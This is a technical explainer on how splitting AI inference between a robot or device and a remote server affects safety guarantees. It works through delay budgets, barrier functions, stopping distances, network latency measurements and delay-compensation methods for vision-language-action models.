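# Safety guarantees when AI inference is split between a device and a remote server

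## What is split, and what a safety guarantee assumes

Many machines that act on the world, such as warehouse robots, smart glasses and laptops running coding assistants, now collect input and carry out actions themselves but run some or all of their neural network on another computer over a network. Engineers call this split or collaborative inference, where inference means running a trained model to get an output. The machine that acts is the *device*, and the remote computer, which may be at a cell tower or in a data centre, is the *server*. *Offloading* means sending a computation from the device to the server, and the *split point* is the place in the computation where data pass between the two.

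Splitting inference between a device and a server makes safety harder to guarantee because it divides control of the system. When a company proves or tests that its robot keeps clear of people, the result applies to a system in which the device, link and server all behave as they were assumed to in the proof or as they did in the test. Once the robot is in use on a pavement, the company may control only the device. A phone network carries the messages, and a cloud provider may run the server and decide when to update it.

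### Why engineers split the work

Most published measurements come from robots that run vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. These models usually output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions that the robot executes while it waits for the next chunk.

A robot may need to offload a model because it runs too slowly on board or does not fit in memory, and today's action models tend to reach the speed limit first. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast models of different sizes could run on different chips. π0, a widely used model with 2.7 billion parameters, could give about 19 answers a second on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer built for robots, and 314 on a B100 data-centre chip. A version scaled up to 16.7 billion parameters still fits in the Thor's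 memory but gives only about two answers a second. A version with 81 billion parameters does not fit, but could give nearly ten answers a second on the B100. These figures are idealised upper limits. The team checked its predictions against a real implementation, which reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed.

Measurements on the same robot computer vary more. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open models in *VLA-HWBench*, and one call took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds before optional optimisation. Only 10 of the 19 configurations produced actions as fast as the benchmark's simulated robot used them, which was one every 50 milliseconds. Model size explained very little of the variation. Speed depended on how many steps the model had to run one after another to generate its actions, and software tuning alone made one model 7.2 times faster. Some of the pressure to offload therefore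 comes from slow software and could ease without new hardware.

Battery life is another reason to offload inference. *VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) cites timings of 76 milliseconds for an unoptimised model on a desktop graphics card and 458 on the Thor. The desktop card has a maximum power rating of 450 watts, which few battery-powered robots could supply, compared with 130 for the Thor. In tests on real wheeled robots, *Hybrid-Parallel* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that running one vision model entirely on board raised energy use by 162%. Offloading saves a limited amount of energy because the robot has to stay ready for the reply, and in the same experiments it still drew about 95% of its power while waiting.

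Cost is another reason to use a server. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) argues for a local server that many robots share, so that a factory doesn't have to put an expensive processor in each one.

### Ways to divide it

The simplest design sends the raw input to the server, which returns a finished answer. In *OpenGlass* (2026), a small chip in a pair of smart glasses captures an image and sends it over Wi-Fi to a host computer, which runs the model and returns speech. The wearer waits an estimated 1.1 seconds for the first sound, including about 0.4 seconds for capture and Wi-Fi. For robots, this design is often the fastest available. Jiang and colleagues calculate that even a consumer graphics card reached over Wi-Fi is faster than on-board computation on the Thor, and that the advantage disappears only on a slow cellular link or with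 a distant data centre. But the device holds no part of the model, so it cannot run the model if the link fails.

Engineers can also cut the network between two layers. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (Okada and Nishio, 2026) gives the standard description. The device runs the "head" of the network, H, on its input x and sends the result z = H(x), a set of intermediate numbers called features, to the server. The server runs the "tail", T, and returns y = T(z). The rover in *Where Should Models Run?* (2026) runs the first layers of its models and leaves the rest to a nearby server. The best split point depends on the model, the rover's processor and the state of the wireless channel. *EcoVLA* (2026) splits action models in the same way between a robot computer and a server with a desktop graphics card.

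Splitting the network between the device and the server helps when the features sent between them are small, but often they aren't. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that they can take up more space than a compressed image. Sun and colleagues found that sending them took up to 70% of total inference time with existing methods. Their robots' wireless link averaged 93 megabits a second indoors and 73 outdoors, where it often dropped to nearly zero.

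A third design pairs a large, slow model on the server with a small, fast one on the device. Google DeepMind built its first Gemini Robotics model this way, reasoning that the large model might not run on the robot. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a "backbone" in the cloud that interprets the scene and the instruction in under 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot that turns the result into movements. The full process, from observation to a chunk of several actions, takes about 250 milliseconds. Because each chunk holds several actions, the robot still receives 50 commands a second. This rate makes its movement smooth, but how soon it can react to something new depends on the 250-millisecond delay.

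Split designs vary in how much the fast part can do alone. The Gemini decoder works from the backbone's output. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), the on-board part combines planning features from an older image with its own view of the present one, so it has current information but still needs the server for its plan. Cao and colleagues put a complete small policy on the device, with about 7.4 million parameters against roughly 3 billion in the server's model. The two models alternate on a fixed schedule. In pick-and-place trials with a real arm, the small model replaced about 70% of the server calls with no observed loss of success. This shows that the device can do without the server for a moment, but doesn't show that it could do so for a minute. *Physical AI* makes the same point about split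 designs generally, that gains in normal operation do not establish resilience to disconnection.

Some devices use remote help only in doubtful cases. *Unified Local-Cloud Decision-Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Sengupta, Shangguan and colleagues, 2024) describes UniLCD, a system that steers a simulated robot through crowds. A small local model proposes each action, and a learned "router" either accepts it or passes the scene to a more accurate model in the cloud. The robot most needs the better model in crowded scenes, where waiting for it is also most dangerous. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo use people in a similar role, which the industry calls *remote assistance*. A car in a confusing scene can request advice or confirmation from remote staff while it continues to drive itself.

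Finally, the whole model may be remote. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code runs a local program that reads files and executes commands, but a model in a data centre makes the decisions. Robots can work this way too. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model that plans a task and calls on other software to carry out the movements. Developers can use it through Google's online AI Studio. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it halted a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed once the area was clear. If a developer uses the online version, that stop also depends on the connection.

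### Keeping the model on board

Inference does not have to be split, and models that run entirely on the device have improved quickly. In June 2025, *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) introduced a version of Gemini Robotics that needs no data network. On Google DeepMind's generalisation tests, it succeeded in roughly 52% to 74% of attempts, depending on the category, compared with 60% to 75% for the flagship model and at most 36% for the best earlier on-device model. The announcement gives no response time for this version, and the 250-millisecond figure applies to the split design.

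Google DeepMind released the successor in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the official description of the model, reports 75.6% success after training on a new two-armed robot, compared with 33.3% for the previous model. It also says that the model generalises poorly to tasks unlike its training data and has trouble with robots that have many joints. For safety, it recommends separate low-level controllers and hardware protections around the model. When the model runs on board, the safety argument no longer depends on the network, but the model can still make mistakes.

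### The path of one request

The *round-trip delay* is the time from taking a measurement to applying the action computed from it. It is longer than the time the model takes to run. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PhyAI*, break the path up to the point where the robot's controller accepts the answer into five parts:

delay = observe + transfer + queue + infer + actuate

The camera exposes and reads out an image, and software prepares it for the model. The robot then packs the data and sends it to the server, where the request may queue behind those of other robots. After inference, the server sends the answer back, and the controller converts it into motor commands. The motors then take time to respond.

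In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured several of these parts on a two-armed robot that folds clothes. They filmed a screen showing a running time code while the arms made small regular movements, which let them separate the camera's lag from the motors' lag.

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Light reaches the camera; camera stamps the image | 17.7 ms |
| Image reaches the host computer | 32.8 ms |
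| Upload, download and queueing | varies with network and load |
| Model runs | 61.6 ms |
| Motors follow the command | 15.3 ms |

The listed times add up to about 127 milliseconds before any network delay, and the model accounts for less than half. When the team cut the model's time to 22 milliseconds, the other 66 milliseconds remained. The robot's joint position data was also about 26 milliseconds out of date.

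Queueing delay on a shared server depends on other users' requests. A server works most efficiently when it processes requests in batches, but batching can add delay. Wang and colleagues found that one data-centre chip could process about 100 requests a second in batches of 32, but each batch took around 320 milliseconds. A robot's delay can therefore grow when other robots send more requests, even if its own link is working normally.

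### Safe sets, barrier functions and safety filters

A hypothetical delivery robot drives along a pavement at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and sends 20 requests a second to a server. It needs one second and one metre to stop, and it travels 10 centimetres between requests.

Suppose a bin stands in the robot's way. The system's state is the robot's distance from the bin, d, together with its speed, v. At 3 metres the robot has plenty of room. At 80 centimetres and full speed, no action can prevent a collision. The *safe set* contains the states from which the system can still avoid harm, so it excludes the second state even though the robot has not yet hit anything.

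A *barrier function* puts a number on this. It is a function h of the state that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the delivery robot, a natural choice is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/4

(The 4 is twice the braking rate.) At 3 metres and full speed, h is 2 metres. At 80 centimetres it is −0.2.

To stay safe, the robot must choose actions that keep h from going negative. The usual rule for a system that acts in discrete steps is

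h(next state) ≥ (1 − g) × h(present state)

where the designer picks g between 0 and 1. The rule lets the robot use up at most a fraction g of its remaining margin in one step. If h starts at zero or above and every step obeys the rule, h can never become negative. A small g makes the robot slow down early, and a g of 1 lets it spend the whole margin at once.

For example, with g = 0.1 and the bin 3 metres away, h is 2 metres and the next value must be at least 1.8. Driving on gives 1.9, so the robot may continue. At 1.8 metres from the bin, h is 0.8 and the next value must be at least 0.72. Driving on would give 0.70, so the robot has to slow down. It can always comply by braking fully, which reduces the distance to the bin and the stopping distance at the same rate and so leaves h unchanged.

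A *safety filter*, which some papers call a shield, is a small program between the controller and the motors that enforces such a rule. It lets an action through if the rule holds and otherwise changes the action, ideally as little as possible. The filter can be simple enough to analyse even when the model that proposes the actions is not. It protects only against the harms that h describes, so this filter would keep the robot away from the bin but would not stop it from delivering a parcel to the wrong house.

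### Three kinds of guarantee

People use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. The argument about h is a proof, so it covers every possible sequence of actions, including untested ones, as long as three premises hold: the bin stays put, the distance reading is right, and the brakes decelerate at 2 metres per second squared on both wet and dry pavement.

No comparable proof exists for most of what a large model does, so developers often rely on a statistical bound on how often the system will fail, stated at a chosen level of confidence. For example, *vla.cpp* (2026) gives 95% intervals for a robot arm's success rate over 20 trials with each computing set-up. Such intervals are wide. If an arm succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the same method gives a range of about 70% to 97% for its true success rate. Showing that failures are rare takes many more trials. To be 95% confident that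 the delivery robot hits something on fewer than one trip in a thousand, its makers would need about 3,000 trips without a collision. Those trips would also have to resemble normal service, including its network conditions.

Tested behaviour is weaker still. It means that the system did the right thing in the situations someone tried. Google's report that its model halted a humanoid near a person is evidence of this kind, as are UniLCD's results. Sengupta and colleagues penalised collisions during UniLCD's training, which trains the robot to avoid them but doesn't limit how many will occur.

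A real system needs a mixture, which a *safety case* brings together. A safety case is a documented, structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. For the delivery robot, it might combine the proof about braking with collision statistics from trial streets and a list of tested hazards. The argument depends heavily on its stated assumptions, and splitting the system adds three that are easy to leave unstated.

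### What the split puts at risk

One assumption is that the server's answer is fresh. An observation, feature or action is *stale* if the world has changed since the measurement it is based on. The rule for h refers to the present state, but a server's answer is always based on a past one. With the first Gemini Robotics model's delay of 250 milliseconds, the delivery robot would travel half a metre, or half its stopping distance, between seeing and acting.

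Another assumption is that the server's answer arrives. The proof assumes that the robot takes a suitable action at every step, and a test over good Wi-Fi implicitly assumes much the same. On a link like the one that Sun and colleagues measured outdoors, some steps will pass with no answer. The guarantee should therefore also cover what the robot does on its own during those steps.

The last assumption is that the answer comes from the model the developers tested. An onboard model stays the same until someone installs a new one, but a server's operator can replace the model, compress it or move it to different hardware, possibly without the robot's owner noticing. Behaviour may differ even if the weights are unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often run the same policy through separate programs for testing and for deployment, and that good behaviour in one "does not automatically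 carry to another". A collision rate from 3,000 test trips describes the model and software used on those trips, and the robot cannot confirm by checking its own hardware that the rate still applies when the server changes.

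## How delay uses up the safety margin

The proof about the delivery robot and the bin applies only if the robot reacts to where the bin is now. If the robot reacts to an older measurement, it can obey the rule at every step and still hit the bin.

Suppose the designer sets g to 1, so that the robot may drive at full speed until its margin h reaches zero and must then brake fully. Without delay, it starts braking 1 metre from the bin and stops just as it touches it. Now suppose that a server does the check, with a round-trip delay of 0.25 seconds, as in the first Gemini Robotics model:

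1. The camera records the bin 1 metre away.
2. The server calculates that h is 0 and orders full braking.
3. The order reaches the brakes 0.25 seconds later. By then the robot has travelled another 0.5 metres.
4. The true value of h is now 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 metres, and the robot hits the bin at 1.4 metres per second.

The server applied the rule correctly, but to an outdated state. A smaller g would make the robot brake earlier and hit the bin more gently or not at all, but the proof would no longer apply.

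### Stopping distance and top speed

If v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking rate, the robot travels v·t before the brakes act. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 2 metres per second, a delay of 0.25 seconds increases the robot's stopping distance from 1 metre to 1.5 metres. Subtracting this longer stopping distance from the measured distance d gives a corrected barrier function, h = d − v·t − v²/(2a). It protects the robot as long as the delay never exceeds t and the robot hasn't sped up since the measurement.

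Therefore, t has to be an upper limit, not a typical value. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses the same formula for an air taxi. Delay in the taxi's main software can vary widely, so the calculation uses the delay of a separate safety layer that has a hard time limit.

The formula also gives a speed limit. If the robot can only see obstacles within a distance D, its stopping distance must not exceed D. Setting the two equal and solving for v gives

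top safe speed = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aD)

If the delivery robot can see 2 metres ahead, the limits are:

| Delay | Top safe speed | Travelled before braking | Left for braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.8 m/s | 0 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 2.6 m/s | 0.3 m | 1.7 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 1 s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m | 0.5 m |

Drone researchers use this equation to decide how much computing power a drone needs. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) applied it to a simulated drone, whose top speed fell from 8.83 to 1.57 metres per second as its response time rose from zero to four seconds. Very short delays matter much less. In an example from *Roofline Model for UAVs* (2021), beyond a certain response rate, responding 100 times as often raises the safe speed by only 0.04%. The delivery robot would likewise gain little speed from cutting a delay of 0.1 seconds to zero,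 so relying on a fast and dependable server would barely slow it.

### When people move too

A person, unlike a bin, can walk towards the robot during the delay. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) extends the speed limit to cases where both the drone and the obstacle move. It also accounts for the time the software takes to decide that an object is a threat.

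Factories have a standard formula for this. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work close to people. The international standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2, took in most of that document in 2025, and the British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has a mandatory annex on separation distance. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give the formula as

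S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S is the smallest distance allowed between person and robot. S_h is how far the person can move, S_r how far the robot moves before it reacts, and S_s how far it moves while stopping. C allows for a body part that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Reaction time enters through both S_h and S_r. A simplified version in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* makes this easier to see:

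S = (v_r + v_h)·t_react + (v_r/2 + v_h)·t_stop + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_r and v_h are the speeds of the robot and the person towards each other. When nobody measures the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second at distances above half a metre. ISO 10218 covers workplaces that exclude the public, so it would not apply to a delivery robot, but the same calculation works for one. For a robot moving at 2 metres per second, each extra 100 milliseconds of delay adds 36 centimetres to the distance it must keep from a person, compared with 20 centimetres for a stationary bin.

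Bricher and Müller tested four neural-network methods of finding people in camera images, all on local hardware, and timed the whole process from an event in view to the robot slowing down. The longest delays ranged from 305 to 812 milliseconds, depending on the method, which added 0.49 to 1.30 metres to the required distance. Delays were longest when the event happened just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. They timed each method for only five minutes, and the safety standards they cite require worst-case times, so a certified system would need a larger allowance.

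Errors in locating people also use up the safety margin. The slowest method located people to within about 15 centimetres, while a method more than twice as fast could be wrong by up to 77 centimetres. The robot finished its task in 22.8 seconds on average with the slow method and 24.8 seconds with the fast one. The test involved only one person and one task, but it suggests that a slower remote model could be the better choice if it measures positions more precisely.

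### Delay margin and the time between messages

Delay postpones a single decision to brake. If a robot corrects its course continuously, delay can also make it swing from side to side because the corrections come late.

Suppose the delivery robot tries to stay on a line along the middle of the pavement. Its sideways offset from the line is y, and it steers back at a speed of k·y, where k sets how strongly it corrects. If k is 2 per second and there is no delay, the offset halves about every 0.35 seconds. With a delay t, the robot responds to its old offset:

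rate of change of y = −k · y(t seconds ago)

The *delay margin* is the delay below which the swings die out, in this example π/(2k), or 0.79 seconds. At exactly that delay, the robot steers according to where it was a quarter of a swing earlier, which is just late enough for its corrections to keep the swing going. With a longer delay, the swings grow. Doubling k to make the robot correct faster would halve the margin to 0.39 seconds.

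A delay within the margin can still be dangerous. If the delay is 0.5 seconds and the robot starts 40 centimetres to the left of the line, it crosses the line and reaches 20 centimetres to the right before it settles. Control engineers would call this system stable, but if there were a kerb 15 centimetres to the right of the line, the robot would drive off it.

The controller also has to work with the last message it received until the next one arrives. In the late 1990s and 2000s, Gregory Walsh, Dragan Nešić, Andrew Teel and others worked out how long the gap between messages can be, a limit they called the *maximum allowable transfer interval*, or MATI. *Wireless Network Design for Control Systems* (2017), a survey, defines it as the upper bound on the time between transmissions for which stability can be guaranteed.

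*A Stochastic Hybrid Approach to Decentralized Networked Control* (2024) gives an explicit formula with three inputs. One, L, limits how fast the gap between the last transmitted value and the true one can grow by itself. Another, γ, measures how strongly that gap disturbs the rest of the system. The third, λ, is the share of the gap that remains after a message arrives. When γ equals L, the formula reduces to

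MATI = (1/L) · (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

For the robot on its line, L and γ both equal k, and each message replaces the old measurement completely, so λ is close to zero. The general formula then gives a limit of 1/k, or 0.5 seconds. This case is simple enough that the exact limit is also easy to find. If the robot holds each command for T seconds, every step multiplies its offset by 1 − kT, so the swings grow only when T exceeds 2/k, or 1 second. The general formula is twice as strict as necessary here because it also has to work for complicated systems.

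Delay and gaps between messages use up the same tolerance. *Stabilizing Transmission Intervals for Nonlinear Delayed Networked Control Systems [Extended Version]* (2016) calculates how far apart messages can be when they also arrive late. Over wireless links, designers often accept staying within the maximum allowable transmission interval (MATI) only with a chosen probability, so the guarantee depends on how often longer gaps occur.

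### Why averages mislead

The delivery robot sends 20 requests a second, or 72,000 an hour. If one request in 1,000 is unusually slow, the robot will have about 72 slow requests an hour, although they barely change the average delay.

Most of those late answers do no harm, because nothing is in the robot's way at the time. But suppose the robot has to brake hard ten times a day and late answers occur at random. One robot would then get a late answer when it needs to brake hard about once every 100 days, and a fleet of 1,000 robots would get about ten a day. The true figure could be higher, since a crowded street has both more people to avoid and more phones sharing the network.

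Engineers describe delay by percentiles. The 99.9th percentile is the delay that one message in 1,000 exceeds. *Performance Evaluation of Parallel Wi-Fi Redundancy with Deferral Techniques* (2025) reports a 99.9th percentile above 17 milliseconds on each of two Wi-Fi links. A controller that needs its messages within 5 milliseconds, and can miss that deadline for at most one message in 1,000, could not use either link alone.

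A system whose average response time is just under the deadline can still miss it often. In *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud*, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replayed video from a humanoid robot's camera and asked vision-language models to choose between moving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping. One model on a server at the edge of a 5G network took 490 milliseconds on average but missed a 500-millisecond deadline in 26% of requests. A compressed version of the same model averaged 391 milliseconds and missed the deadline in fewer than 2% of requests.

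### Measured delays

5G networks can in theory reach delays of a few milliseconds, but ordinary users rarely experience them. *Third-Party Assessment of Mobile Performance in the 5G Era* (Rizvi, Heidemann and Plonka, 2025) studied traffic between mobile users and a global network of web servers. Only the best-served 5% regularly had a minimum delay below 20 milliseconds.

For robots and vehicles, the network path is only part of the delay. In *ReDrone5G*, Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026) flew the same drone over a commercial 5G network in Türkiye and a private one in Norway, and measured the time between sending a command and receiving the acknowledgement. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) measures the delay in remote driving, including delays from the camera, the operator's screen and the vehicle's controls. *Direct-V2X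 Support with 5G Network-based Communications* (2026) estimates the delay for messages between vehicles by adding the delays of each part of the network.

| Source | Link | Typical delay | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehmood and colleagues | Commercial 5G, with a VPN | 98 ms (mean) | 5% above 150 ms |
| Mehmood and colleagues | Private 5G | 67.5 ms (mean) | 5% above 73 ms |
| *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* | Commercial 5G | 498 ms (median) | 25% above roughly 530 ms |
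| *Direct-V2X Support with 5G Network-based Communications* | 5G, one operator | 17–29 ms (mean) | 0.01% above 51–78 ms |

Even these measurements can miss rare delays. Mehmood and colleagues averaged their data over one-second windows, which smooths out short spikes. On the private network, these averages differed little, but the delay of successive messages varied by about 24 milliseconds, more than twice as much as on the commercial network. The remote-driving tests collected a little over 100 measurements each, too few to find a one-in-1,000 event.

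In the vehicle estimates, the delay between the mobile network and the application's server averaged 10 milliseconds but reached 43 at the 99.99th percentile. Crossing to another operator's network through a distant exchange point added 13 milliseconds on average and 99 at the 99.99th percentile. Someone who tests a robot on only one operator's network could miss this added delay.

Wi-Fi delays can be far longer. *BLADE* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 336 million video frames that a cloud gaming service sent to volunteers through 200 Wi-Fi access points. The wired part took less than 200 milliseconds for all but one frame in 10,000, but the total including Wi-Fi could exceed a second.

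Guo and colleagues traced the problem to how Wi-Fi devices share a channel. Each device waits a random time before it transmits. If two transmissions collide, both devices choose their next waiting time from a range twice as long, so other devices can repeatedly transmit first. Sending the data took under 5 milliseconds even at the 99.99th percentile, but waiting for a turn took more than 200. In a "drought", an access point delivers nothing to a user for 200 milliseconds, so about four answers in a row would reach the delivery robot late. Moving the server closer would not shorten this wait. The team's new method of sharing the channel cut the longest delays more than fivefold under heavy load, but the access points have to run it.

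Hosted models add computing time to the network delay. In the tests by Yet and colleagues, a round trip between Singapore and a data centre in Mumbai took about 84 milliseconds, while complete answers took 513 to 640 milliseconds on average. No set-up returned more than 33% of its answers within half a second. All answers arrived within one second, but each set-up handled only 903 requests, so a true failure rate of one in 1,000 could easily go unnoticed.

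The delivery robot's safe speed depends on t, the delay its designer assumes. If the designer assumed 0.1 seconds, the robot would drive at 2.6 metres per second. During a one-second stall it would travel 2.6 metres before the order to brake arrived, so it would hit an obstacle that came into view 2 metres away. To allow for such a stall, the robot would have to drive at 1.5 metres per second all the time.

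### Compensation by prediction

A controller can recover some of this loss by predicting where the robot will be when the command arrives and choosing the command for that state. *Where to Put Safety?* (Beger, Chen and Hirche, 2026) describes the usual method. The device time-stamps each measurement, and the server keeps a record of the commands it has recently sent, including those that have not yet taken effect. The server starts from the old measurement and runs those commands through a model of the robot's motion to predict the state.

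In the example at the start of this section, the server would receive an image that shows the bin 1.5 metres away. The delay is 0.25 seconds, and the server's last five commands all told the robot to keep driving at 2 metres per second. Using this information, the server would predict a distance of 1 metre and order full braking, and the robot would stop in time.

The same idea repairs the barrier function. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, check the predicted state instead of the measured one:

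h(next predicted state) ≥ (1 − g) × h(predicted state)

(The team works in continuous time, and this is the equivalent rule for a robot that acts in steps.) If the prediction is exact, the predicted state responds to each new command without delay, so the original proof applies to it. The proof also requires that the commands already on their way keep the system safe until the first new one takes effect, as *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) states explicitly.

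Brakes have limits too, and a late response often has to be harsher. A filter may have no command available that both keeps a safe distance from an obstacle and stays within the maximum braking force. Kiss and colleagues derived a condition that designers can check to rule this out, and demonstrated the method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control.

Prediction cannot undo a command already on its way or reveal something the camera had not yet seen. If a child steps out from behind a parked car, the robot still travels v·t before it can respond, so the speed limits in the first table still apply. In the separation formula, prediction accounts for the robot's own movement during the delay, because the server knows which commands it sent, but the person's movement stays uncertain. At 1.6 metres per second, someone could be 80 centimetres in any direction from their last recorded position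 after half a second.

The method also needs a model of how the robot moves. Simple equations work well for a wheeled robot on flat pavement but less well for an arm that handles soft objects. Engineers have other ways to help learned policies cope with late information.

### Why variable delay is worse

Prediction works best when the delay is constant, because the server then knows how far ahead to look. Suppose the delay varies between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds and the server always assumes the average, 0.25. At 2 metres per second, its prediction can be wrong by up to 30 centimetres in either direction. The average delay is the same as before, but the robot needs an extra margin to cover the error.

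Beger and colleagues separate delay into a known constant part and an unknown remainder for this reason. Both parts make a remote safety check less tolerant of disturbances, and the unknown part subtracts directly from the disturbance the check can tolerate. Kiss and colleagues handle the uncertainty with an extra safety term that is largest near the edge of the safe set, so the robot drives normally when it has plenty of room. *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (2022) describes an earlier design of this type, which combined prediction with an extra margin to control a connected truck. It performed better than designs that ignored the delay or treated all of it as a disturbance.

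Time stamps help only if the clocks are right. In *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety*, Malik (2026) simulated two robots whose paths crossed, using a barrier function that changed with time. When one clock jumped back by 0.9 seconds, the required distance suddenly grew, the filter could not find a valid command and the robots crashed. Malik's alternative uses no clock. It adds a fixed distance to the safety margin, because a robot cannot have moved further than its top speed multiplied by the delay. This is simpler and more robust than prediction, but the robots keep the extra distance even when the network is fast. Beger and colleagues reduce the clock problem by taking all time stamps on the device.

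A designer can also make a variable delay constant by holding early answers until a fixed time. If every command in the example were held until 0.4 seconds after its measurement, the server could predict accurately again. The robot's top safe speed would be 2.1 metres per second, compared with 2.4 for a constant delay of 0.25 seconds. This works when the longest delay is not much longer than the average. On the Wi-Fi links that Guo and colleagues measured, the device would have to wait more than a second for every answer. A practical system needs a shorter limit and has to treat any later answer as missing.

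## Learned policies that receive late information

The corrected braking rule works because the delivery robot's distance to the bin can be wrong by at most its speed times the delay. For vision-language-action models, no comparable formula gives the largest error that an old image can cause.

### Why a short delay can cause complete failure

Developers usually train these models on recordings of people operating a robot. Each training example pairs the camera images and joint positions from one moment with the operator's action at that moment. For example, if the operator lowers the gripper whenever the image shows it 10 centimetres above a cup, the model learns to do the same. If the image is half a second old, the gripper may already be touching the cup when the model sends the command to lower it.

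The inputs can also contradict each other. For example, a server might combine an old image that shows the gripper above the cup with a newer joint reading that places it at the rim. No training example contains that combination, so good results in training are no evidence of what the model will do.

*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* measures the effect of outdated images on OpenVLA-OFT, a model with 7 billion parameters. The team gave the model current joint positions with images of different ages and compared its actions with the operators' actions. On a normalised scale, the average error was 0.020 with a current image, 0.165 with an image 5 steps old and 0.421 with one 20 steps old.

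The error grew gradually, but the success rate on whole tasks fell sharply. The team used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm that takes 20 steps a second. Without delay, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 93% to 99% of attempts, depending on the type of task. With random delays of up to 10 steps, or half a second, it succeeded in 4% to 26%. With delays of up to 40 steps, it never succeeded. A likely reason is that a wrong action takes the arm to a position the operators never put it in, where the next action is likely to be worse.

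### Moving while the server computes

A robot could avoid the mismatch by standing still until each answer arrives, but the pauses slow it down and the people around it keep moving. Many newer systems instead play back the current action chunk while the server computes the next one. If an answer takes δ seconds and each action lasts Δt seconds, the delay in steps is

d = δ/Δt, rounded down

When a new chunk arrives, its first d actions are already out of date, so the robot skips them.

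Switching between chunks also causes problems. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the example of an arm that is moving over an obstacle when a new chunk arrives that would take it underneath. Either path would work, but switching halfway requires a violent movement, and averaging the two could send the arm into the obstacle. When they tried averaging on a real two-armed robot with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, the arms swung so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

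Their solution, real-time chunking or RTC, makes the new chunk continue the old one. It works with models that start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk over several rounds. During the refinement, RTC does three things:

1. It fixes the first d actions to the ones the robot will carry out while it waits.
2. It pulls the next actions towards the old chunk, with a force that fades for later actions.
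3. It leaves the last actions free to follow the new image.

The team tested RTC on six tasks, including folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. Robots using RTC worked as fast with 200 milliseconds of added delay as with none, while a robot that paused for each answer became steadily slower as the delay grew. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that simulates delay during training and teaches the model to continue from actions that are already fixed. This removes RTC's extra computation. In real tests of building boxes and making espresso, the new version was as fast and successful as the old.

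RTC makes the movement smooth but leaves the robot slow to react. The model in the first study produced chunks of 50 actions that lasted 20 milliseconds each. Suppose the robot requests a new chunk every 25 steps and each answer takes 6 steps. If someone reaches into its path just after the camera takes an image, the robot may not respond for 31 steps, or 0.62 seconds. The stopping-distance formula should use this figure rather than the 6-step delay. RTC also requires the delay to be no more than half a chunk, here half a second. The Wi-Fi stalls that Guo and colleagues measured could last twice as long.

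### Predicting positions and correcting old plans

A server can predict where a robot will be when a command arrives, and *VLASH* (2025) applies this idea to learned policies. It adds the movements already under way to the arm's last known position and gives the model the result, together with the old image. The model is trained on old images paired with later positions. The prediction covers only the robot, so if someone moves a cup during the delay, the model still receives an image of the cup in its old place.

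Sendai, Alvarez and Matsushima (2025), in *Leave No Observation Behind*, use a current image instead. Their method, A2C2, adds a small network that runs at every step. The network takes the latest image, the action planned for that step and that action's position in the chunk, and outputs a correction. The large model needs no retraining.

Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared these methods on LIBERO using one small base model and constant delays:

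| Method | Success without delay | Success at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to each new chunk on arrival | about 61% | 10–12% |
| RTC | about 75% | about 20% |
| RTC with delay simulated in training | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH, trained for delays up to 8 or 16 steps | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| A2C2 | about 70% | about 58% |

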